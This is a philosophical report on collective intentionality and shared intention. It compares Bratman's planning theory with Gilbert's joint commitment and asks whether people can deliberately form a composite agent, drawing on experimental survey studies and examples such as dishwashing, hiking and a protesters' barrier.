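# Can Several Agents Deliberately Form a Further Agent with Intentions of Its Own?

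## What it means for several agents to form another agent

People attribute intentions both to the members of a group and to the group itself. A neighbour might say that a couple intend to open a bakery and, years later, that the bakery intends to open a second branch. The second remark seems to be about a single thing, the business, which might keep its aim after both founders have left. Philosophers who study collective intentionality (how beliefs, aims and intentions can belong to more than one person) disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true. If they are, several people might be able to form a further agent deliberately, by committing themselves together to a course of action. That agent would act on intentions of its own and have the people who formed it among its parts.

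Whether "they intend" and "it intends" describe different facts can matter a good deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of lawsuits against tobacco companies. People hold a company literally responsible, and responsibility for a deliberate act seems to require that someone intended the act. If only the staff intended it, the blame belongs to individuals, some of whom did very little. The company is one more party to blame if it intended the act. The same article points out that describing what groups want helps people predict what groups will do. This is some evidence that the descriptions are true, though false theories sometimes predict well too. Neither consideration requires a group mind, since "The company intends to expand" could be literally true entirely because of facts about the people who work there.

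### What an intention does

Much of the debate starts from a view of individual intention that the philosopher Michael Bratman has developed since the 1980s. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) illustrates it with a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. Having decided where to go, the traveller has to work out how to get there, and so buys an airline ticket. A ticket to Paris for the same dates is no longer an option. Details such as the route from the airport to the sister's house can wait, because plans are normally partial and people fill them in as they go. Unless new information turns up, the traveller does not keep reconsidering whether to go.

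So an intention settles something, guides later action and constrains further plans. Desires constrain us less. Bratman (1984) observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person can, without being irrational, want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational. Intentions also differ from beliefs. Bratman (2008) remarks in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that someone who expects to offend a fellow guest at a party through awkwardness doesn't need to work out how to do it. Someone who intends to offend the guest does.

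The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention reports that some philosophers regard the supposed requirements of consistency and coherence as a myth, and that others take intending to be a kind of believing. Still, Bratman's list of roles gives a rough idea of what to look for when someone claims that a group intends something. For example, a dozen people who all wish that the village had a playground do not yet intend, together or as a single agent, to build it, because they have settled nothing and nobody has to fit other plans around it.

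### Two ways of reading "they"

Grammar makes it easy to move from talking about several people to talking about one thing. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) uses examples to separate the possible readings. "The fans left the stadium" has a distributive reading, on which what the sentence ascribes to the fans holds of each of them. It is true because each fan left. "The fans completely blocked the road" has a collective reading, on which it is true of the fans taken together, because the road is so wide that even the largest fan blocks hardly any of it.

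Sentences about intention seem to allow both an individual and a collective reading. In a 100-metre sprint with a single winner, "The twins intended to win the race" means that each twin intended to win it. If the twins are instead partners in a three-legged race, it is natural to read the sentence collectively, as ascribing one intention to the pair.

The collective reading does not by itself imply that anything exists besides the individuals. The fans block the road together, and there is no additional thing that blocks it. Here, a *plurality* means some individuals taken together, not a further thing that they make up.

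Philosophers disagree about whether to take the collective reading of "intended" at face value. Butterfill cites Kirk Ludwig, who argues that people can accept everything they ordinarily say about collective action without believing in plural agents. Butterfill replies that Ludwig has shown only that the way people talk does not force anyone to believe in plural agents, not that there are none. Only a parliament can pass a law and only a corporation can declare a stock dividend, and Stoutland (2008), by contrast, holds that only such social agents can *intend* to do these things. Individual actions are essential to passing a law, but no individual can pass one alone. This point concerns a group described as "it" more than one described as "they", and an opponent can grant that no legislator passes a law alone while denying that anything other than the legislators has the intention.

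### Three strategies for shared intention

Philosophers use the term *shared intention* for whatever makes an activity something people do together rather than merely side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from John Searle. People are scattered around a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make exactly the same movements, but as dancers performing a piece written for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together, although the people running from the rain also coordinate well enough to avoid collisions. Searle concludes that the difference lies in what the runners intend.

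"Share" is ambiguous here. Two people who each have a quarter share, in a weak sense, the property of having a quarter. They share something in a stronger sense if they own one quarter between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which makes this comparison, adds that only the stronger sense helps to explain acting together. Butterfill distinguishes three strategies for explaining the stronger sense.

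On the plural subject strategy, an intention can have more than one subject, just as siblings can have the same parent. A *plural subject* is two or more individuals who are together the subjects of one intention. They do not form a further agent. The twins in the three-legged race would have one intention between them, but its subject would be just the two of them, and if one ceased to exist, no pair would remain to carry on. One objection is that whatever has an intention must have a mind, with a whole range of other attitudes. Hans Bernhard Schmid accepts that requirement but sees no good reason to think that plural subjects could not meet it. A drawback, Butterfill points out, is that on a view like Schmid's, two strangers who lift a pushchair onto a bus together would probably not be a plural subject, because they lack the long, close connection that a shared mental life requires.

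The phrase "plural subject" can mislead because the philosopher Margaret Gilbert also uses it, and her use has shifted. Smith (2015) notes in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* that in 1989 she described plural subjects as "unified, complex entities", and in 2006 she wrote of people constituting a "supra-individual unit", which sounds very much like a further agent. She later appears to have withdrawn the suggestion. Smith takes "plural subject" to mean only the jointly committed people themselves.

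The aggregate subject strategy does bring in a further agent. Butterfill defines an aggregate subject as a subject that has other subjects among its proper parts. He compares it to the Portuguese man o' war, a sea creature made up of polyps, each born as an animal in its own right. The polyps may change while the creature remains, so it cannot be identical with the polyps it has today. Other authors write "group agent" or "corporate agent". This report uses *composite agent* for a single agent whose parts include agents and which is distinct from them. To intend anything, a composite agent must have intentions of its own that could at least in principle differ from those of its parts.

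The reductive strategy uses neither idea. Its defenders hold that a shared intention is a pattern of ordinary individual intentions and beliefs. For "we intend to cook dinner" to be true, the pattern must include more than my intention to cook dinner and yours, since we could both have those intentions while cooking separate dinners in separate kitchens. Most of the work on this strategy tries to specify what else the pattern must include.

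These strategies usually appear in the literature as rivals. Butterfill thinks each may be right about some cases, partly because people can make a theory of shared intention true of themselves by acting as it describes.

### Bratman's account and the continuity thesis

The best-known reductive account is Bratman's. Suppose that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. Somewhat compressed, Bratman's conditions are these:

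1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, and through detailed plans that are compatible with the other's.
3. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
4. All of this is out in the open between them.

"Travel together" in the first condition has a thin sense that covers even two strangers on the same plane. Otherwise Bratman's explanation of acting together would be circular. The second condition excludes a traveller who means to take the other to Boston in the trunk of a car, and one who plans to get a companion who would rather drive onto the train by trickery. The two plans need not match. If one traveller cares only about the departure time and the other only about the price, both plans can be satisfied.

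The third condition answers a worry. A person can intend only what is to some extent in their control, and whether *both* people travel is also up to the other traveller. Bratman replies that, when each intention lasts only as long as the other, each traveller can be confident that keeping their own intention helps to sustain the other's, and that the trip will then happen. The intentions may depend on each other for ordinary reasons, such as that going alone is no fun or that each traveller needs the other's help to board the plane.

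Given these conditions, ordinary individual rationality is enough to explain why the travellers cooperate. If one traveller intends that both get to Boston and knows that the other cannot manage the luggage, then helping with it is a means to something the first already intends. Failing to help would be the same sort of mistake as planning a trip and never buying a ticket. Bratman can therefore explain why the pair coordinate, bargain over details and help each other without appealing to a third party who wants them to.

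The account rests on what Bratman calls the continuity thesis. He holds that small-scale joint activity among equals requires nothing fundamentally new, whether in concepts, metaphysics or norms, beyond individual planners who know enough about one another's minds. Gilbert's rival theory rests on joint commitment, which people make together and which none of them can cancel alone unless they have some special understanding (Gilbert 2022, *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*). Bratman regards joint commitment as a new ingredient, and argues that theorists should avoid new ingredients if they can.

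Smith doubts that Bratman avoids introducing a new kind of state. People ordinarily understand an intention through its connections with the beliefs and desires of whoever has it, and Bratman denies that two people on a trip generally have a joint web of beliefs and desires to which a joint intention could connect. What they share then functions much like an intention but is not one. So either Bratman has introduced a new kind of state, or "shared intention" is only a label for the individual intentions on the list and explains nothing that they do not. Bratman could accept the second option and keep the list, but then "they intend" would not ascribe to the travellers jointly the kind of state that "she intends" ascribes to one of them.

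A second limit, which Bratman acknowledges, is that the conditions are meant to be sufficient for shared intention, not necessary. They show that people *can* act together without a composite agent, which leaves open whether some groups are composite agents anyway. Butterfill adds that the continuity thesis does not exclude composite agents outright, since a whole with people as its parts need not be more novel than other objects with parts. According to Butterfill, no published counterexample to Bratman's account has won general acceptance, but this counts against the other strategies only if at most one of the three can be right.

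### Acting jointly, composing an agent, and making one on purpose

Discussions of group agency often treat three questions as one, although their answers can differ: whether some people are acting jointly, whether they compose a further agent, and whether they can form that agent deliberately.

If Bratman is right, people can act jointly without forming something that has intentions. In his example, two friends walk down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger keeps pace beside them, bumping into neither. The friends are acting jointly, and the stranger is not part of their action. But Bratman denies that the pair in such cases is normally a subject that intends, because the friends share too few attitudes.

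People may also be part of a larger agent without acting together toward its aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student in rocket technology who is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. The student wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage, and does not care about the Soviet Union. If the United States is an agent, then the student is part of an agent that is trying to win the race, but has not joined anyone in trying to win it. The encyclopedia uses the case to question whether larger agents can explain shared activity. The case also shows that a member's indifference to an aim is weak evidence that the larger agent lacks it.

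To form an agent deliberately, the people involved must aim at a new agent, or at something that amounts to one, and their actions must bring it about. The polyps that make up a man o' war have no such aim. Butterfill mentions finance professionals who all exploit the same tax loophole, with interests so closely aligned that the damage looks like the work of a single beast with many hands. If that beast is an agent at all, nobody meant to create it. People who do aim at a new agent could still fail, and end up as only a well-coordinated group that calls itself "we".

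Deliberately forming an agent together can look circular. People presumably need a shared intention to do it, and if every shared intention belonged to a composite agent, a composite agent would have to exist before the first one could be made. A reductive account of the founders' intention avoids this problem. Two people can share an intention in Bratman's sense to found something when they are the only agents involved. Accepting his account of how they act together leaves open whether what they create is an agent. Bratman, and separately Christian List and Philip Pettit, have defended mixed positions that are roughly reductive about small informal groups but not about institutions.

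The cases below take the question of deliberate making one step at a time, beginning with two people and a pile of dirty dishes.

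## Two people wash the dishes: making an agent by joint commitment

Andrea and Heinrich have finished dinner and the sink is full. Andrea says, "Shall we do the dishes?" and Heinrich says, "Sure." On Bratman's account, the exchange matters because of the intentions it gives each of them. On Gilbert's account, they have also made a joint commitment, which takes both of them to make and both to cancel.

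An agreement like this is about the simplest way people might create a composite agent on purpose. Unlike the polyps in a Portuguese man o' war, Andrea and Heinrich are not physically attached to each other, so if they are parts of a single agent, something else has to hold that agent together. Butterfill, who uses this example in the lecture notes *Joint Action Lecture 05*, raises the possibility that a joint commitment does this.

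### How a joint commitment works

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, starts with the decisions people make by themselves. If Heinrich decides to go running tomorrow, he has committed himself, so other things being equal, he now ought to run. This "ought" means only that something has gone wrong if he neither runs nor changes his mind, not that he has a moral duty to run. He can end the commitment whenever he likes by changing his mind. Gilbert calls this a personal commitment.

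To make a joint commitment in the basic case, Andrea and Heinrich must each openly express a readiness to join with the other in committing them both. Each must really be ready, and the two expressions must be common knowledge between them, meaning that everything is out in the open. Once these conditions are met, the commitment exists. It is not a pair of personal commitments, and it doesn't arise from a trade of conditional promises, in which Andrea commits herself to washing if Heinrich dries and Heinrich then obliges. The parties don't need to make an explicit agreement either. In one of Gilbert's examples, someone tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they become jointly committed by exchanging pleased glances and starting to work out the details.

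In Gilbert's odd formulation, the parties commit themselves to emulate, as far as they can and through what each of them does, a single body that intends to carry out the task. So Andrea and Heinrich must act, between them, roughly as one person would who intended to get the dishes done. Such a person would not wash the same plate twice, or leave the pans because they thought somebody else was washing them. Gilbert also allows "person" or "agent" in place of "body", a word that causes trouble for tasks such as lifting a table, which one body could not manage. *Joint Action Lecture 05* points out how little of this formula is collective. A single body that intends to wash up is an ordinary individual with an ordinary intention, and the arrangement is joint only because of who made the commitment.

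Suppose Heinrich puts down the towel halfway through and announces he is done. He can stop, but according to Gilbert he is at fault unless Andrea has agreed to it. In Gilbert's own example, Queenie and Rom are walking to the next town to go shopping. When Queenie slows down, Rom tells her to hurry up and she apologizes. When she later declares that she is going no further, he is likely to think that she can't just decide that, because they are on their way to the shops. He would react differently if she had asked whether he minded, or if they had agreed beforehand that she could turn back at any point.

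Rom has the standing to demand that Queenie hurry and to rebuke her if she refuses, which a passer-by would not have. Gilbert explains this standing by how the commitment was made. Rom and Queenie together imposed a constraint on the actions of each, and so, in her phrase, they have "put their dibs" on those actions. Each co-owns the actions the other is committed to and can demand them as owed. Rom can have the standing to rebuke Queenie without being justified in doing so. If a rebuke would make her seriously ill, for example, he should keep quiet. The obligations are also not moral ones, since two people who jointly commit themselves to something evil owe each other their parts in it, even though neither ought, all things considered, to go ahead.

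*Joint Action Lecture 05* raises a doubt about this explanation. Gilbert compares the parties' standing with that of a single person. Heinrich can berate himself if he breaks a personal commitment, and so, she thinks, every party to a joint commitment can berate any party who breaks it. Butterfill thinks the closer parallel would be for the parties *jointly* to berate *themselves*. Several people can block an aisle together without any one of them blocking it, and likewise Andrea and Heinrich may have a standing together that Andrea doesn't have by herself. Gilbert's talk of co-ownership is a partial answer. One of two owners of a house can usually tell a trespasser to leave without consulting the other, but cannot sell the house alone. Gilbert's explanation works only if demanding is more like telling the trespasser to leave than like selling the house, and co-ownership alone doesn't settle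 which it is like.

### From a commitment to a further agent

So far there are two people at a sink and a commitment that binds them. The argument that they have also made a third agent goes further than anything in Gilbert's account of shared intention. What follows is a reconstruction, which uses her materials but which she does not herself put forward:

1. Each party can commit its own future actions.
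2. Together, the parties can commit all of those actions.
3. What the parties jointly hold, the whole that they compose holds.
4. So the whole has a commitment that governs its future actions.
5. Such a commitment, when it guides action, is an intention.

If all this is right, the intention to do the dishes belongs to a whole that has Andrea and Heinrich as parts and is identical with neither. That whole is then a composite agent, provided that having one intention is enough to be an agent.

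Gilbert accepts something close to the first two steps, although the question of how far people can settle their future actions in this way belongs with the case of two people who agree to take a walk. The third step moves from a claim about two people to a claim about one thing, and it assumes that Andrea and Heinrich compose a whole. The idea of a joint commitment doesn't guarantee that there is such a whole, or that what is true of the two people transfers to it. The case of a human barrier tests that transfer better than the case of washing dishes. The fourth step follows from the earlier ones if what the whole does consists of what its members do.

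The fifth step relies on Bratman's account of what an intention does for one person. It settles a question, guides later action and limits what else the person can plan. A joint commitment can play a similar role for several people. Gilbert imagines Will and Xenia, who share an intention to paint a house. If Will proposes a reasonable way to divide the work, Xenia already has some obligation not to reject it on a whim. If Will's share includes buying the paint, he may form a personal intention to go to the garage and start the car. Gilbert adds that shared intentions, on her account, are fairly stable and seem subject to much the same demands of consistency and coherence as personal ones.

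In *On Collective Action*, Kisolo-Ssonko (2014) reads Gilbert as holding that people can really pool their wills and so form a plural agent. He thinks her theory leaves it unclear how being bound by a collective will fits with individual autonomy, and he proposes to fix this by applying Bratman's planning theory to the collective agent itself. As he acknowledges, Bratman would not support this use. Kisolo-Ssonko also denies that a plural agent requires a suspect "social realm" separate from the people in it.

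### Who makes the commitment?

Joint commitment raises a worry about bootstrapping, because somebody has to make the commitment. If the composite agent makes it, that agent existed before the act that was supposed to create it. If Andrea makes it by herself, it is only a personal commitment, which she can drop when she likes.

Gilbert accepts that only "the 'one' who created" a commitment can rescind it, but answers that in the joint case this "one" is the parties together. People can do together what none of them can do alone, as the football fans did when they blocked the road, and no additional thing has to exist for them to do it. Andrea's "Shall we?" and Heinrich's "Sure" are each the act of one person. To express readiness in this way, each needs only to understand what it would be to be jointly committed, and people can understand that before they are. If expressing readiness itself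 required a joint commitment, they would need an earlier commitment in order to make this one, and a still earlier one before that.

This seems right, but it means that the pair created the commitment, and not the whole that the pair composes. Since the power to cancel a commitment belongs to whoever created it, only the pair can cancel this one. So the composite agent, if there is one, starts with an intention that it did not form and cannot give up, while Andrea and Heinrich can remove that intention by agreeing to leave the dishes until morning. Human agents are not normally in that position. Still, what makes something an intention is arguably its function, whatever its origin, and a defender of the five steps can say that a new agent's first intention has to come from somewhere.

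### Does Gilbert believe in a further agent?

Gilbert's earlier talk of a "supra-individual unit" suggests that jointly committed people make up something over and above themselves, but she rules this out in her 2009 article. There she uses "plural subject" as a label for people who are jointly committed in some way, and warns that the label implies only that they are so committed, not that any further thing exists.

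In a note to the same article, she says that she had sometimes written that the parties commit themselves to *constitute*, as far as possible, a single body, but now finds it more helpful to say that they *emulate* one. A plurality of human beings "does not and cannot" constitute a single body in the sense that one human being does. She still accepts the older phrase if it means that people constitute such a body exactly to the extent that they manage to emulate one. Emulation alone would give no reason to believe in a further agent, since people can imitate a single agent without forming one.

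The evidence that Gilbert later withdrew the suggestion of a further entity is indirect. Smith reports that Bratman, in his 2014 book, cites private correspondence with her and a then recent quotation. Yet a sentence in her 2013 book *Joint Commitment* sounds like a return to the earlier view. According to *Joint Action Lecture 05*, she writes that those who manifest a collective phenomenon "have created a third thing" and are its parts. Butterfill takes the third thing to be the single body that the parties emulate. The book collects her essays, so she may have written the sentence well before the withdrawal. One can also loosely call a couple or a team a "thing" without meaning that it is an agent.

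On balance, it would be a mistake to cite Gilbert as a defender of composite agents. Her considered view seems to be that Andrea and Heinrich are the subjects of the commitment and that there is no third agent. She takes only the first two of the five steps. That doesn't refute the later steps, but anyone who wants them would have to defend them without her authority.

### When everyone has privately given up

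Gilbert argues that a shared intention can survive even when none of the people who share it still intends to carry it out. If she is right, this would considerably strengthen the case for a further agent. A composite agent must have intentions that could in principle differ from those of its parts, and this would be a simple example of such a difference.

Gilbert's case is about two hikers, Ned and Olive, who plan to climb to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that the top will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but puts off telling Olive. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive replies that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks that Olive's reply is true, and that it would be true even if Olive, too, had secretly decided to turn back.

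Gilbert's second argument starts from a point Bratman makes, that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. She holds that an agreement by itself immediately makes it true that "we intend" to do what we agreed on. If both claims are correct, people can share an intention without having the matching intentions individually. Bratman rejects Gilbert's claim. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, quote his reply about the hikers, that after Ned's change of mind "they no longer have a shared intention" to reach the summit.

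In *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, Kopec and Miller (2018) try to break the deadlock with a more extreme case. A government at war asks for volunteers to build an important bridge. Every volunteer happens to be a conscientious objector who privately means to obstruct the war effort, and none knows this about the others. They openly agree to build the bridge as a team. Then one loses a crucial piece of equipment, another mixes the concrete wrongly, and so on, and the bridge is never finished. An official who has worked out what is happening tells her superior that the volunteers don't share an intention to build the bridge. Kopec and Miller find it obvious that she is right. Yet on Gilbert's theory, the volunteers' open agreement should suffice for a joint commitment and hence for a shared intention.

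Gilbert could object that the saboteurs were never really ready to commit themselves, so they never formed a joint commitment. Kopec and Miller reply by changing the story so that the volunteers begin sincerely and turn to sabotage only when they learn that the war is unjust. They think the official's remark is still true. They also ask why individual intentions should matter so much when people set up a shared intention and so little afterwards. Gilbert might say instead that the official means only that none of the volunteers intends to build the bridge, which is true and which Gilbert never denied. But the official is explaining why there is no bridge, and it would be strange for her to add that the team does intend to build it.

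If Andrea and Heinrich have each secretly decided to leave the burnt pans, each would still owe the other an explanation, and neither has been released from their joint commitment. But nothing is now leading towards clean pans. The fifth step of the argument counts a commitment as an intention only "when it guides action", and accepting this qualification already means accepting most of what Kopec and Miller want. So the hikers can no longer serve as an example of a whole that intends something its members don't. At most, they are an example of a whole that is still *committed* to something its members have abandoned.

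Kopec and Miller also argue that people can share an intention without any joint commitment. A shop manager stops two strangers and tells them that each will win a $500 gift certificate if, between them, they can bring four sundae ingredients to a checkout within twenty seconds. Two of the ingredients are on one side of the shop and two on the other. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can speak. They sprint in opposite directions, glancing back to check on each other, and succeed. They surely acted together, but if one of them had wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no right to rebuke her, since she had agreed to nothing. A defender of Gilbert could reply that the backward glances expressed readiness for joint commitment. Even if Kopec and Miller are right, though, the example does little to weaken the argument for a further agent. That argument requires only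 that joint commitment is one way of making such an agent, and there may be many other ways of acting together that don't make one.

### Is joint commitment an extravagance?

Bratman objects that joint commitment is an unnecessary new ingredient. Smith thinks this objection is unfair and that neither theory adds more to the world than the other.

Smith observes that, in practice, Bratman and Gilbert require much the same of people like Andrea and Heinrich. Both must persist when the job turns out to be harder than it looked, be flexible about who does what, and help if the other falls behind. If they can't find a way to work together, they must change the plan or drop it. Gilbert's demands seem stricter, but Smith traces this to a difference in how the two states end. A shared intention of Bratman's kind ends as soon as either party gives up his or her own part of it, whereas a joint commitment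 lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to cancel it. On Gilbert's view, even someone who makes a purely personal decision owes it to himself or herself to carry it out, so owing doesn't require a second person.

Bratman can reply that he has described sufficient conditions for shared intention in entirely familiar terms. Smith answers that Gilbert has too, and more briefly, since on her account it is enough that people agree to do something. Bratman explains what a shared intention consists in, whereas an agreement only brings a joint commitment about. Smith sees nothing wrong with that, because he takes a joint commitment to be an "upshot state", like having promised. To have promised is to have done something in the past and not yet have kept the promise or been released from it, and no one complains that philosophers have failed to say what a promise consists in after it is made.

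Smith does not pursue a difficulty with this comparison. Gilbert suggests that an agreement is itself a joint decision, by which people become jointly committed to endorsing a plan. If so, agreements, though familiar from everyday life, already contain the joint commitment that Bratman finds suspicious. Smith's comparison works better if agreeing can be explained without joint commitment.

He also sees an advantage for Gilbert's account, because people often agree to a plan they dislike. Heinrich might agree to wash up because he has run out of excuses, while hoping that the hot water fails and planning to slip away if his sister rings. Smith doubts Bratman can say that Heinrich *intends* that they do the dishes, but Heinrich has certainly agreed to it.

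But none of this makes a composite agent any easier to form. The theory that Smith finds so simple involves only the minds of the individual people. And his comparison with promises makes the fifth step look harder. A promise affects what happens only because people remember it and have beliefs about it, and Smith says the same is true of a joint commitment. If Andrea and Heinrich both forgot that they had agreed to do the dishes, the commitment would still exist but would have no influence. So it can guide them only through two ordinary memories, and an opponent of the argument will say that nothing guides them except these memories and the intentions they prompt. A defender might answer that an individual's intentions also work through memory. But then the defender needs to show that two people's memories can belong to one agent, which takes more than an agreement about the dishes. Smith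 himself thinks that an intention needs a web of other attitudes around it.

### Do people think that acting together binds them?

In much of their dispute, Gilbert or Bratman describes a case and the other disagrees about it, so some philosophers have asked larger numbers of people what they think about such cases. The answers matter more for Gilbert than for most theorists, because she holds that people who share an intention *understand* that they owe it to each other to do their parts, and that this obligation is simply part of sharing an intention.

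Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2019), in *Normativity in joint action*, ran six online studies with a total of 898 American adults. Each participant read one version of a short story and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 6. In one story, Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, helps push for a few seconds, or says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In the last two versions, he leaves without a word. Participants rated whether he should tell Will that he is going. The median rating was 0 when he only walked past, 4 after the brief push and 3.5 after the long one. Ratings of whether he had any obligation to help in the first place didn't differ significantly between the versions, so the duty to give notice seems to come from pushing together.

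The results on the right to complain were less clear. People did not find it much more acceptable for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?" when Alexander had helped him, perhaps because it sounds ungrateful. The researchers then used a story of Bratman's in which two people meet on Fifth Avenue, walk and chat for a few blocks, and then part when one of them leaves. Bratman thinks neither is obliged to get the other's permission before leaving. Participants gave the person left behind more of a right to object than when the two merely happened to walk side by side, but the median rose only from 0 to 1. The effect on whether the person leaving should say so was much larger.

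Another story tests Gilbert's claim that the obligations aren't moral. Two men are breaking into a cash machine at night when the one holding the bag walks out. The median rating of his obligation to notify his partner was 5, against 0 in a comparison story about two people grabbing notes from a malfunctioning machine. But the burglary was also more immoral, so the study couldn't separate the effect of acting together from that of wrongdoing. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, tried to separate the two with 326 participants and stories in which people return the machine's money to the bank. The median for the thieves was again 5. For people returning the money according to a joint plan it was only 2, not significantly higher than for people who returned it without one. In a second study in the article, describing the people as friends made them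 seem more "together" but did not change what participants thought they owed each other.

Gilbert requires the other person's consent to leave, which is a stronger requirement than a duty to say that one is leaving. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, asked 214 Americans whether a walker who leaves *has to* seek permission. The median response was 0 for two people walking separately, 0 for a brief chatty walk, 1 for a longer description with more laughter, and 3 when the two had promised to walk together to a certain street. They conclude that the need for permission comes from promising and not from acting together. The difference between the promise and the friendlier walk was not statistically significant, so this conclusion goes slightly beyond the data.

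Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, argues that the surveys don't count against Gilbert. The researchers asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" seek permission, and we should do many things that we don't have to do. Participants may also have been thinking of moral duties, which aren't the kind Gilbert means, or of mere politeness, which would fit Bratman's view. Löhr also doubts that a bond is much of an obligation if either party can dissolve it just by saying so.

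Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, repeated two of the stories with 101 new participants and asked whether the walker *should* seek permission. The median was 0.15 for the brief walk and 4 after a promise, and neither differed significantly from the earlier result. This deals fairly well with the point about wording, although they did not try the reverse change and ask whether people "have to" give notice. The study doesn't show what kind of duty participants had in mind, which Gomez-Lavin and Rachar say they deliberately left open. If they are right about permission, an ordinary joint activity without a promise binds people rather loosely, and an agent that depended on such a bond would last only until somebody gave notice. Andrea and Heinrich are better placed than the walkers because they at least made an agreement.

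The studies by Michael and Butterfill bear more directly on the idea that an intention can outlive the intentions of the people who share it. In the first of three preregistered experiments, 92 participants read a version of Gilbert's hiking story. Ned and Olive were either still going to the top, or had both secretly given up, or had never been hiking together at all. In every version, Olive told Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." A second experiment, with 91 participants, replaced this with "We will walk to the top of the hill." Participants rated their agreement that Olive's statement was accurate, and that the two had a commitment to walk to the top, from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

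| Question | Both still going | Both secretly given up | Hiking separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our intention is…" is accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| They have a commitment (first experiment) | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| "We will…" is accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| They have a commitment (second experiment) | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

Gilbert's theory predicts that the first two columns should be similar. Instead, the hikers who had given up got ratings much like those of people who had never had a joint plan. Answers about whether the hikers had an *obligation* didn't vary with the story, possibly because the word is too strong for a hike. A third experiment, with 63 participants, gave Gilbert's theory more support. When two tennis players had both privately decided to stop early, participants found the statement "We are playing a 5-set match" about as accurate as when the players meant to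 finish, though they thought the players were less committed.

Olive has already decided to turn back when she speaks to Pam, though, so some participants may have marked her statement down because it misled Pam, whatever they thought about the pair's intention. Michael and Butterfill warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few stories. They also note that both parties had given up in every test case, so Gilbert may still be right that one party cannot end a shared intention alone. But the case in which both give up is the important one for the question of a further agent. If only Ned has dropped out, any remaining intention could simply be Olive's. When both have, only the pair as a whole could still have the intention, and most people did not seem to think it did in the hiking story.

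## Protesters form a barrier: what a whole inherits from its members

The argument about Andrea and Heinrich works only if whatever they jointly hold also belongs to a whole that they compose. Washing up is a poor test of this because it is hard to say what the whole would be. Butterfill gives an example where the whole is obvious. Some protesters form a barrier, and the barrier blocks an entrance.

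Only the protesters, acting together, form the barrier. The barrier seems to be something in addition to them. Right now it consists only of these protesters, but if one goes home and a newcomer takes their place, the same barrier is still there. It could even survive an assault in which some of the original protesters died.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the barrier is distinct from the protesters. The American president has had a veto since 1789, but "the American president" has referred to different people over that time, and "the barrier" might do the same. A defender of the distinction can answer that human bodies also replace their parts, and that "Heinrich" doesn't just refer to whichever cells make up his body at a given time.

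The Portuguese man o' war is an animal made up of smaller animals. Its tentacles drag prey towards digestive polyps, which surround the prey and break it down with enzymes, while other polyps handle reproduction. Butterfill's glossary entry *Aggregate Subjects* describes it as an animal that can swim and eat, and whose swimming and eating is not just a matter of its constituent animals swimming or eating. His lecture notes *Aggregate Subjects vs Plural Subjects* go further and deny that the polyps even *collectively* eat. That is debatable, because if football fans can block a road together, then polyps that catch a fish and polyps that digest it could well be eating it together. But the man o' war suggests that a whole can get its abilities from the way its parts divide the work, rather than inheriting them from the parts.

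### Which properties pass up

The third step of the argument about the dishes relied on an inheritance principle: if some things compose a whole, and they jointly have a property, then the whole has that property too. Plural logic, which lets one variable stand for several things at once, gives a compact way to write this. Let *xx* be some things, *y* a single thing and *F* a property:

If *xx* compose *y*, and *F*(*xx*), then *F*(*y*).

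*F*(*xx*) means that the things have *F* together, without referring to any group or set. *Aggregate Subjects vs Plural Subjects* quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought it "haywire" to suppose that someone eating a bowl of Cheerios is eating a set, when they are eating the Cheerios. So the whole, *y*, is something in addition to the things, and the principle makes a substantial claim about it.

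Suppose that two protesters, who weigh 70 kg and 80 kg, form a barrier by standing shoulder to shoulder in a narrow doorway.

| Property | The two protesters jointly | The barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing 150 kg | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking the door | Yes | Yes |
| Being two in number | Yes | No |
| Having formed the barrier | Yes | No |
| Being able to survive a change of protester | No | Yes |

Weight and blocking fit the principle, but number and forming are counterexamples to it as it stands. The protesters are many and together formed the barrier, while the barrier is one thing and did not form itself. The last row shows that the reverse principle also fails, since a whole can have a property that its members jointly lack.

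A defender therefore needs a narrower principle that still covers commitment. Weight and blocking depend on which matter is where and what it does to other things. The barrier is made of the same matter as the protesters, in the same place, so it could hardly differ from them in what it weighs or blocks. How many things there are depends on what one is counting. Forming the barrier is a relation the protesters have to it, and it can't have that relation to itself.

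A whole also doesn't inherit properties that consist in how its members relate to each other. The two protesters may be old friends, but the barrier they form has no friendships. This is a problem for the argument about the dishes. Andrea and Heinrich agreed *with each other*, and on Gilbert's theory each now owes the other his or her part. But the whole they compose hasn't made an agreement with anyone, so it can't inherit a joint commitment with everything Gilbert includes in one. At most, it could inherit the property of being committed to getting the dishes done.

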